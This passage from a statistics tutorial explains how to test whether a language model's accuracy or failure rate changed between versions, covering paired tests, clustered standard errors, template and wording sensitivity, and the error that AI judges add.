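The number of changed scores is not a reliable measure of how much a model has changed. Dutta and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a change in 5% or more of the scores should count as significant. Kübler and colleagues show that this rule can flag changes that aren't significant and miss ones that are. On the small model, the 8-bit weights and the 8-bit cache changed almost the same share of scores, but only the cache made the model less accurate. On the 70B model, the 8-bit cache changed 4.2% of the scores, which the rule would ignore.

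Scores that change in opposite directions cancel out in the average but still add noise. A paired test therefore needs more prompts to detect a given difference in accuracy when a larger share of the prompts are discordant, meaning that only one version answers them correctly.

The developer should be careful with her own 28 discordant prompts for the same reason. When she ran the old version twice, the two runs disagreed on 22 prompts, 11 in each direction. So 28 disagreements are not many more than she would get with no change, and her evidence comes from the split of 20 to 8. If she reads the 20 new failures to find what went wrong, she should expect the old version to fail many of those prompts some of the time too.

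### Removing prompts that never change

Because questions on which the two versions agree do not affect the test, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose scores are unlikely to change. They tried this on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult exam questions, by running the original model ten times with some randomness in its answers and removing the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. The remaining 6,807 questions, a little over half, included 89% of the changed scores for the 8-bit cache and 86% for the 4-bit weights.

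Trimming the prompt set suits quantization, which changes a model only slightly, so the answers most likely to change are those to questions the model already answered inconsistently. It is riskier for a developer who has retrained a model or rewritten a rule, because an entirely new kind of failure would appear on prompts that the old version always passes, and trimming would remove them. The developer could use a trimmed set for quick checks during development and the full set before release.

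Trimming also inflates the apparent difference, because the same net number of changes is divided by fewer prompts. To estimate the change on the original set, she would have to divide by all 400 prompts and assume that the discarded ones had no net change.

### Graded scores and repeated answers

McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail from each version on each prompt. Some graders give marks on a scale instead, and averaging several answers to a prompt produces fractions. In these cases, the developer can still compute the paired standard error from the differences in score on each prompt, or use one of two methods that rely on computer simulation.

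The paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference would vary with another set of prompts. The computer draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps the two versions' scores on each prompt together and calculates the average difference. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the average differences form a confidence interval.

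A permutation test simulates the case where the two versions are equally good. In each round, the computer swaps the versions' scores on each prompt with probability 1/2, then calculates the average difference across all prompts. If *k* of *m* rounds produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

Turning graded scores into passes and fails discards information. Kübler and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8-bit weights on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored each answer by its overlap with reference answers. The average fell from 59.2% to 58.2%. A permutation test on the scores gave a p-value of 0.0014, compared with 0.047 from McNemar's test when they counted every score above 0.5 as a pass.

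Repeated answers to the same prompt still do not count as separate prompts. If the developer ran every prompt four times and got identical answers, counting each run would turn 20 against 8 into 80 against 32 and double the z-score to 4.5. She should average the scores for each prompt before comparing the versions.

Wang shows that for large sets of pass-or-fail scores, the bootstrap, the direct variance formula and the coin-tossing argument behind McNemar's test (the "sign test") give nearly the same answer, so the choice of method hardly matters. In the example, the z-score is 2.28 with the variance formula and 2.27 with McNemar's test. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the quantity being estimated is complicated.

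### A rule of thumb for published scores

Published reports rarely include results for individual prompts, so outsiders usually cannot compute a paired standard error. Wang offers a shortcut. Across many pairs of models on tests of correctness, with one answer per question, he found that the paired standard error was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score:

SE[*A* − *B*] ≈ SE[*A*]

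The developer's figures fit this well. The standard errors of her two rates are 1.19 and 1.43 points, and the paired standard error is 1.31. An outsider using the rule would have estimated a z-score between 2.1 and 2.5.

Wang explains the pattern with a simple model. Suppose two models have the same chance *u* of answering a given question correctly. The probability that exactly one of them is correct is then 2*u*(1 − *u*). If *u* follows a particular U-shaped distribution with average *p*, meaning that most questions are either very easy or very hard, this probability averages *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a single model's score.

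The rule can greatly overestimate the standard error when two versions are nearly identical and give their most probable answers. For the 8-bit cache on the small Llama model, it predicts 0.31 points, but the true paired figure was 0.19. It underestimates the error on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, because the two versions' results are then almost unrelated and pairing gains little. Like his other findings, the rule may not hold for refusals or rule-breaking.

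He also works out what pairing and repeated answers can achieve together on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
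| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Each method reduces only one of the two kinds of noise, so using either alone helps little. Using both can reveal differences three to six times smaller.

### Which prompts get worse after an update

Many individual results can change even when the average barely moves. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions fell by 0.6 points. Of the 951 questions the old version answered correctly, the new one got 277 wrong, but it also correctly answered about 260 that the old one had missed. McNemar's test would find no significant difference in accuracy, but the change could still matter to users who relied on those 277 answers.

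Some of those changes are noise, since Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, took ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions from the same two Llama versions. He classed 425 questions as reliably changed because their success rate had changed by more than a set threshold. A comparison of single answers at temperature zero missed 179 of these, and 83 of the 329 changes it found were not reliable by his standard.

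His standard is lenient, though. He uses one threshold for every question, and for the Llama pair it is a change of two answers in ten. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would cross that threshold by chance about half the time. He also shuffled the version labels for a second pair of models, from the Qwen family, and found that chance could account for the number of questions that got worse. So the count of 425 is probably too high.

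Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update. They studied five updates on six benchmarks, using signals such as the new version's confidence in its answer and how much the two versions' word probabilities differed. They scored each signal by how often it ranked an answer that became wrong as riskier than one that stayed correct. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

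No signal worked best everywhere. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence ranked the pair correctly 82 to 85% of the time. On harder mathematics problems, it did so only 57 to 68% of the time. Adding a comparison of the versions' probabilities improved the ranking there in three of the five updates. Such comparisons also helped most often on programming problems, but the HumanEval results come from only 10 to 17 spoiled answers per update. Combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

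These figures cover only questions that the old version answered correctly, and a developer doesn't know which those are in live traffic. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the success rate of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 59 and 63%. They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they report, by 1.8 points on HumanEval. That gain is about three problems, and they picked the signal after seeing the results.

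## How should related and reworded test prompts be counted?

McNemar's test treats the developer's 28 discordant prompts as 28 independent coin tosses. That is reasonable if somebody wrote each of the 400 prompts from scratch. But test writers often save effort by inventing a few situations and rewording each one many times.

Suppose her 400 prompts are 40 scenarios with 10 paraphrases each. In one scenario, a user claims to be the account holder's wife and asks for his address. If retraining has made the new version more likely to accept such claims, it will probably fail on several of the ten wordings, and counting each failure separately would largely count the same problem several times. The ten paraphrases form a cluster, a group of prompts whose results tend to be correlated.

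### The clustered standard error

An ordinary standard error uses only each score's own distance from the average. The clustered version also checks whether prompts in the same cluster lie on the same side of it. For the score of a single version, Miller gives the formula

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub> (*s*<sub>*i,c*</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>*j,c*</sub> − *s̄*) )

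where *c* runs over the clusters, and *i* and *j* over the prompts within a cluster. When two paraphrases both score above the average, or both below, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

To compare two versions, the developer applies the same idea to the difference *d* on each prompt, which is 1 if only the new version fails, −1 if only the old one fails and 0 otherwise:

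SE<sub>paired, clustered</sub> = (1/*n*) √( Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*d*<sub>*i,c*</sub> − *d̄*)(*d*<sub>*j,c*</sub> − *d̄*) )

The sums over *i* and *j* look laborious, but together they equal the square of the cluster's total deviation. She therefore needs only the net number of new failures in each scenario. Suppose her 20 new failures and 8 old ones fall like this:

| Net new failures in a scenario | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
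|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | 8 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average is 12/40, or 0.3 per scenario, and the squared distances from 0.3 add up to 52.4. The clustered standard error is √52.4 / 400, or 1.81 points instead of 1.31. Her 95% interval now runs from −0.5 to 6.5 points, almost as wide as in the unpaired calculation, so the clustering cancels nearly all the precision she gained from pairing.

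### The design effect

A simpler formula shows what drives the increase. Take a cluster of *m* prompts whose differences each have variance *σ*², and let *r* be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum is *mσ*² from the prompts themselves plus *rσ*² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *mσ*², the variance without any correlation, gives the design effect:

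design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Economists call this the Moulton factor. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, point out that the second term grows with cluster size, so ignoring clusters does the most harm when they are large. With 1,000 prompts per cluster, a correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11.

In the table of scenarios above, the differences correlate at 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and dividing the z-score of 2.27 by √1.9 lowers it to 1.65. On the normal approximation, the p-value rises from 0.023 to 0.10. Other correlations would have given other answers:

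| Correlation between differences | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent prompts | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 2.27 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 276 | 1.88 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 (the example) | 1.9 | 211 | 1.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 108 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

A correlation of just 0.04, too weak to notice by reading through the results, would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05.

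Paraphrases still carry some information. At a correlation (*r*) of 0.1, ten paraphrases of one scenario are worth about five unrelated prompts, but even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/*r*, or ten. An evaluator with time to write more prompts will therefore gain more from new scenarios than from new wordings.

### How much clustering matters in real tests

Miller measured both kinds of standard error with Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages.

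| | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore measure a model's score about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would. RACE-H loses little precision, partly because it has only three or four questions per passage.

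These ratios apply to the score of a single model, not to a comparison between two versions. Pairing removes much of the effect of passages that are hard for both versions, so the differences usually correlate less than the scores do. But a rewritten rule may change the model's behaviour in some scenarios and not others, which makes the differences correlate. The developer therefore has to compute the correlation from her own differences.

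### Choosing the clusters

The formulas work for any pattern of correlation inside a cluster, but only if different clusters are independent. Two prompts therefore need to be in the same cluster if a change that affects one would probably affect the other. Paraphrases, translations, questions about the same document and turns of the same conversation are obvious cases. Prompts that a language model generated from one seed example are easier to miss.

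Often more than one level of clustering is plausible. Her 40 scenarios might rely on eight kinds of manipulation, such as impersonation or false urgency. If the new version has become more vulnerable to impersonation in general, results on all the impersonation scenarios will worsen together, and clustering by scenario will still give too small a standard error. In simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, clustering too finely produced many false alarms, and more of them as the sample grew while the number of clusters stayed the same. Clustering too coarsely reduced power somewhat and also produced some false alarms, especially with few clusters.

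One rule of thumb is to cluster at the coarsest feasible level, but this is dangerous when it leaves only a handful of clusters. A more cautious rule is to try each plausible level and keep the one with the largest standard error. This sacrifices some power, so a developer who cares more about missed changes than false alarms may not want to follow it blindly.

The right clustering also depends on how she obtained the groups. If her eight kinds of manipulation are examples of many that users might try, they are a sample, and another eight might have given a different result. But if her company's policy lists exactly eight, and the test covers all of them in the right proportions, another test set would have the same eight, so she doesn't need to treat them as a random draw and clustering by scenario is enough.

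### When there are few clusters

The formula estimates the variance from only 40 scenario totals, however many paraphrases she writes. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that when there are few clusters, standard errors computed this way tend to be too small, sometimes much too small. In the extreme case, if all 400 prompts belonged to a single cluster, the deviations from the overall average would add up to zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero.

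Two corrections are standard. The first multiplies the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of clusters. The second replaces the normal distribution with the *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails. A 95% interval then extends 2.02 standard errors on each side of the estimate for 40 clusters and 2.78 for five, instead of 1.96. In the example, the corrections raise the standard error to 1.83 points and the p-value to 0.11. When all clusters are the same size, she can get the same result by averaging the differences within each scenario and running a paired *t*-test on the 40 averages.

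These corrections may not be enough when clusters differ greatly in size or a few of them dominate the result. MacKinnon and colleagues would expect the usual methods to work well with 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations each, but they give two further methods for harder cases. One is the cluster jackknife, which recomputes the difference leaving out each cluster in turn and derives the standard error from how much the difference changes. It also identifies clusters with a large influence. For example, leaving out the scenario with four net new failures reduces the developer's rise from 3 points to 2.1.

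The other method is the wild cluster bootstrap, which they recommend using routinely. For an average difference over clusters of equal size, its usual form amounts to randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters, as if the two versions had swapped places in those scenarios. For her data, 14.5% of the possible sign patterns give a net difference of 12 or more failures in either direction, so the p-value is 0.145. The exact McNemar test, which ignores the clustering, gives 0.036.

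With five clusters there are only 32 sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. The developer then needs more scenarios, because reanalyzing the old ones cannot provide the missing evidence.

### Mixed-effects models

The clustered standard error is "design-based": it comes directly from the observed deviations and assumes no particular pattern within clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* proposes describing the scores with a mixed-effects model instead:

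*s*<sub>*i,c,m*</sub> = *μ* + *α*<sub>*m*</sub> + *u*<sub>*c*</sub> + *δ*<sub>*i,c*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*i,c,m*</sub>

Here *μ* is the overall average and *α*<sub>*m*</sub> is the effect of model *m*, a fixed number to estimate. The cluster's difficulty, *u*<sub>*c*</sub>, and the question's difficulty, *δ*<sub>*i,c*</sub>, are random draws, and *ε* is the remaining noise. Standard software estimates all the parts together.

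This approach handles any number of models and clusters of unequal size, and it shows how much of the variation comes from clusters and how much from individual questions. But it assumes that the correlation between two questions in the same cluster is equal for every pair and every cluster. The paper suggests computing both kinds of standard error where possible, because a disagreement between them is a sign that this assumption fails.

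The results also depend on including the right terms. The paper applies the statistical model to six small language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. The first version included a term for the subject but none for the individual question, and it gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models, close to the unpaired figure. Adding the question term lowered the standard error to 1.30, close to the paired figure of 1.28.

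For comparing two versions, a more important omission from the equation above is a random effect for each combination of version and cluster. The developer has to add this effect to allow for a version changing more in some scenarios than in others. Without it, subtracting one version's score from the other's on the same question removes both *u*<sub>*c*</sub> and *δ*<sub>*i,c*</sub>, leaving only independent noise. The model therefore treats the differences within a cluster as uncorrelated, which in the running example would give a standard error of about 1.31 points rather than 1.81. The paper presents Miller's paired, clustered formula as a special case of its model, but the two agree only if the correlation between differences is zero.

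Mixed-model software can also miss weak clustering. When the paper fitted a simpler mixed model to weakly clustered pass-or-fail data, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero. The design-based formula is easier to check when a developer is comparing two versions on one average, but the mixed model is more useful for comparing many versions at once.

### A template shared by every prompt

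Prompts can also be related by sharing a template. Many tests wrap every question in the same text, such as "Answer the following question with a single letter", or put the same system prompt before every conversation. A test set of 400 such prompts has only one template. A different template might have given a different result, and adding questions with the same template will not average out that variation.

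In simulations reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), intervals that ignored the choice of configuration contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because they kept narrowing around a result that depended on one configuration.

Part of the problem disappears in a paired comparison. If a template makes both versions fail 5 points more often, the gap between them stays the same. What remains is the interaction between version and template, meaning that a template hurts one version more than the other. To see its effect, write the difference on prompt *i* with template *t* as

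*d*<sub>*i,t*</sub> = Δ + *a*<sub>*i*</sub> + *g*<sub>*t*</sub> + *e*<sub>*i,t*</sub>

where Δ is the true average difference, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is how far the change on this prompt departs from it, *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is the same for the template, and *e*<sub>*i,t*</sub> is everything else, including prediction noise. Messing gives a general formula for the variance of an average over several questions and several wordings. Applied to these differences, with *n* unrelated prompts each sent with all *T* templates, it becomes

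Var(*d̄*) = *σ*<sub>*a*</sub>²/*n* + *σ*<sub>*g*</sub>²/*T* + *σ*<sub>*e*</sub>²/(*nT*)

Adding prompts shrinks the first and last terms, but shrinking the middle term requires more templates. With only one template, the clustered standard error can't be used to estimate the middle term, because the whole test set is a single cluster and the formula gives zero.

Suppose the developer's 3-point rise would vary between templates with a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that, apart from the variation between her 40 scenarios, the rest of her noise is prediction noise. She then has these options:

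| Design | Answers per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One template, one answer per prompt | 400 | 2.07 points |
| Four templates, each on a quarter of the prompts | 400 | 1.88 points |
| One template, four answers per prompt | 1,600 | 1.77 points |
| Four templates, each on every prompt | 1,600 | 1.54 points |

The second design takes no more work than the first, apart from writing the templates, so there is little reason to use only one template. With one template, the standard error could not fall below 1 point, however many scenarios she used. If she sends every prompt with every template, she can also compute the rise separately for each template and see whether it varies, though with only four templates her estimate of that variation will be rough.

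Template noise matters when the wording is used only in the test, or when other companies build products on the model and write their own system prompts. If the developer places the same system prompt before every real conversation, that prompt is part of the version rather than a source of noise, and she should test with it.

### How much templates change the results

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They varied only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they tried ten random formats and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for any model was 76. These gaps overstate ordinary variation because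 they compare extremes. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so the median gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.

Their most relevant result for comparisons is that changing the prompt format can reverse which model leads. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were significant under McNemar's test on 1,000 questions. The test had correctly ruled out chance in the choice of questions, but each result held only for its own format.

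These models were from 2023, and the scoring may have exaggerated the effect. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the other listed options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that methods like this one, or rigid rules for extracting an answer from the text, often mark good answers as wrong. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and compared these scoring methods with an AI judge that read the written answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points when scored by option probabilities and half a point when scored by the judge.

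On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognized equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the AI judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary. Better scoring doesn't remove all the instability, though. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the rankings of four open models under different templates correlated at only 0.50 with the judge, up from 0.15 without it. Human annotators found that on 27% of the questions they checked, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right, although most of these changes cancelled out in the averages.

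A more lenient scorer is the right choice only if users would accept the same answers. When a program has to read the model's answer, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure. But if format doesn't matter and the new version writes "The answer is (B)" where the old one wrote "B", a rigid scorer will give the new version a lower score even if it is just as capable. Reading some of the failed answers is a quick way to find out whether they failed only because of their format.

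Newer models also lose accuracy when prompts are reworded. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording of eight public benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and tested six open models along with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models include two successive versions of one model, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, so we can see which effects of rewording cancel when versions are compared. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, from the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

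| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Range over all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 7.1 | 7.5 | 6.5 to 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or new lines around the prompt | 10.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 to 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases, explanations | 5.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 to 5.7 |

Typos lowered the accuracy of both Llama versions by over 7 points but would hardly have changed the gap between them. Quotation marks and blank space around the prompt would have changed the gap by nearly 4 points, more than the developer's 3-point rise. Paraphrasing had only a small effect on most models, though GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points.

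Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. However, even a swap between two nearly equal models counts as an altered ranking, and some swaps would happen by chance. They also attribute up to half of the variance in correctness to the changes in wording. They ran each prompt only once, so that share includes prediction noise, and they describe it as an upper bound.

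Other tests show much smaller effects of wording. Messing tried four wordings of the instructions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and the choice of questions accounted for most of the rest. His procedure for dividing a fixed budget therefore added new questions first, and new wordings only after the questions ran out. At the larger budgets, its error was about half that of a design with a single wording.

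### Rewording as a yardstick

A developer can measure how much wording matters by rewording her prompts, keeping everything else the same, and seeing how far the score moves. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used this approach to study social bias in ten open models. His score measures how strongly a model favours a stereotyped sentence over its opposite, with 0.5 meaning no preference. In seven other languages, the average score was 0.007 to 0.030 lower than in English, which an auditor might read as less bias.

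Kumar then reworded the 362 English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back. This changed the average score by about 0.008, which he calls the noise floor. The 0.007 drop in Spanish was within that range, but the drops in Hindi, Swahili and Korean were clearly larger.

The noise floor helps readers judge the size of a drop, but it doesn't replace a significance test. Kumar calculates that with about 360 items, the average change would typically be about 0.008 in either direction even if rewording had no systematic effect, because scores on individual items rise and fall by much more. Most of his floor therefore reflects the limited number of items. To test which drops were real, he compared each translated item with its English original and randomly flipped the signs of the differences. Of the 70 combinations of model and language, 28 showed a reliable drop.

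The drop appeared in all 70 combinations, but these results are not independent, because all ten models read the same translations and one clumsy translation could lower ten scores at once. Kumar therefore also averaged each item's change across the ten models and compared it with the change from rewording, using the item as the unit of analysis. Hindi, Swahili and Korean still showed a clear drop; Arabic, Chinese and French were borderline; and Spanish showed no detectable drop.

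To adapt the method, the developer would run both versions on her original prompts and on a reworded set, then compare the two estimates of the rise. The change in the old version's failure rate is less informative, because rewording can make the prompts harder for both versions without changing the rise. If the rise is 3 points on the original prompts and close to zero on the reworded ones, she should examine the original wording before blaming the retraining.

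## How much error does an AI judge add?

The calculations for the 400 prompts assume that the old version's 24 failures and the new version's 36 are all real, and that the grader missed none. People who read all 800 answers carefully might come close to that accuracy. Developers often use an AI judge instead, a language model that reads each answer and labels it according to written instructions.

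### Random and systematic error

If the developer runs the judge twice on the same answers, some labels will change. This random error makes the scores more variable, so an ordinary standard error already includes it. The error may be fairly small. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the judge.

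Rerunning the judge does not remove systematic error. For example, a judge may always miss rule-breaking that the model presents as fiction. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how often a judge is wrong, whatever the cause. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

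Random mistakes can also bias the measured failure rate, because acceptable answers outnumber failures. Suppose a judge gives the wrong label at random 3% of the time. Among 1,000 answers with 60 real failures, it will miss about 2 failures and wrongly flag about 28 acceptable answers, so the measured failure rate will be about 8.6% instead of 6%. Taking the majority label from several runs would remove most of these mistakes, but not those the judge repeats in every run.

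### How a judge shrinks a difference

A flagged answer is either a real failure that the judge caught or an acceptable answer that it flagged by mistake. If *p* is the true failure rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *FPR* the false-positive rate, then

observed rate = *Se* × *p* + *FPR* × (1 − *p*) = *FPR* + (*Se* − *FPR*) × *p*

Suppose the true rates are 6% and 9%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3% on both versions:

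| | True rate | Real failures flagged | Acceptable answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| New version | 9% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 10.8% |

About a third of the old version's flagged answers are not failures. When she subtracts one observed rate from the other, the first *FPR* in the formula cancels, and the true difference is multiplied by *Se* − *FPR*, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. Statisticians call this factor Youden's index. Here it is 0.87, so a true rise of 3 points appears as a rise of 2.6.

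The wrong labels also add noise. If the judge's mistakes on the two versions are independent, they increase the paired standard error from 1.31 points to 1.73. The expected z-score falls from 2.28 to 1.51, and she would need about 2.3 times as many prompts to restore it. A judge with the same error rates on both versions can easily hide a real difference, but it will not create one when the true rates are equal.

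### When the judge changes too

Now suppose that both versions fail 6% of the time, but the judge's false-positive rate was 3% when it scored the old version and is 5% when it scores the new one. The observed failure rate rises from 8.2% to 10.1%, an apparent increase of 1.9 points, although the true failure rate is the same. Testing more prompts makes this false increase look more statistically significant. The unpaired z-score would be about 0.9 with 400 prompts per version and about 2.9 with 4,000.

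This can happen when a developer compares today's scores with those saved from the previous release. Since then, someone may have edited the judge's instructions, or the company that supplies the judge may have updated it. A developer who saves the answers as well as the scores can fix this by rescoring both versions' answers with the same judge.

### When the new version is judged differently

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change, unless the change lies entirely in the judge's blind spots. But the same judge may have different biases before and after. For example, if retraining makes the model explain a rule before following it, the judge may mistake more of its acceptable answers for violations.

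Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for the resulting error. Each version has a bias of

*bias* = *FPR* × (1 − *p*) − (1 − *Se*) × *p*

and the observed difference departs from the true one by the new version's bias minus the old version's. High overall accuracy is therefore no assurance that a comparison is right.

In Crayton's experiment, six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under several different prompts. Fixed rules checked each reply for unsupported claims, and an AI judge decided unclear cases. This combined scorer agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 replies, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 replies) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. A test did not rule out equal rates (p = 0.11).

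Crayton then obtained better evidence by comparing the two scorers on 300 matched pairs of replies. According to the automatic scorer, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than neutrally asking it to reconsider. The gap was only 2.3 points according to the reference rater, with an interval from −3.2 to 7.8. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both scorers. The choice of scorer can therefore change a conclusion, but the experiment doesn't show which scorer was right, because the reference rater was also a language model.

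An exam with known answers avoids that problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but an AI judge scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen, with an interval far from zero. On Youden's index, where 0 means the judge's labels carry no information, the judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Successive versions of one model probably differ less in style than Gemma and Qwen do, so this example is closer to a worst case than to a typical release.

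Shared mistakes are another source of unequal errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. A developer whose judge is closely related to the tested model is therefore likely to miss some of the failures the two models share.

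### Rare behaviours

For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, even a false-positive rate of 1% is far too high. Among a million answers, 100 are real cases, and a judge with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the flagged answers are real cases.

If the true rate doubled, the judge would flag about 90 more answers, raising the observed rate from 1.009% to 1.018%. A rise in the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.01% would add slightly more flags than that, so the developer could not tell a doubling from a tiny change in the judge, even by scoring more answers.

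People would have to read about 10,000 flagged answers to find 90 real cases. A second judge with the same error rates could cut that to about 180 answers, 81 of them real cases, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. People would also have to read a random sample of unflagged answers to find out what both judges missed, and the sample would have to be enormous because cases are so rare.

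### How much the choice of judge matters

Messing had three AI judges classify 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe. He varied the judges' instructions and temperature and repeated every combination eight times, for 50,760 judgments in all. The judges agreed on most answers but differed on borderline questions, such as whether a refusal was adequate. This disagreement over particular answers accounted for 44% of the total variance, while the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 5%.

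In the April 2026 version of his paper, Messing calculates that the usual standard error, from one judge with one set of instructions, was 43% too small on these data. For MMLU, which needs no judge, the figure was 57%. Kaplan summarizes the finding as standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. Messing's figures are for scores, not for differences between two versions, so a developer comparing versions can't simply widen her intervals by that amount. Using the same judge for both versions cancels its general strictness but not disagreements over borderline answers, because the two versions give different answers.

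Messing projects that using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance on the safety data. Averaging over judges can also make scores more accurate, though it doesn't correct mistakes that all the judges make. One test used 4,676 conversations in which people had chosen the better of two answers. When judges rated answers on a five-point scale, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human choice from 67.0% to 72.5%. When they compared the answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

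### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, she can solve the formula for the observed rate to get the true one:

*p* = (observed rate − *FPR*) / (*Se* − *FPR*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It turns 8.2% back into 6%. In practice, she has to estimate the error rates by having people label some answers that the judge has also scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

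Var = [ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *FPR*(1 − *FPR*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *p*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> ] / (*Se* − *FPR*)²

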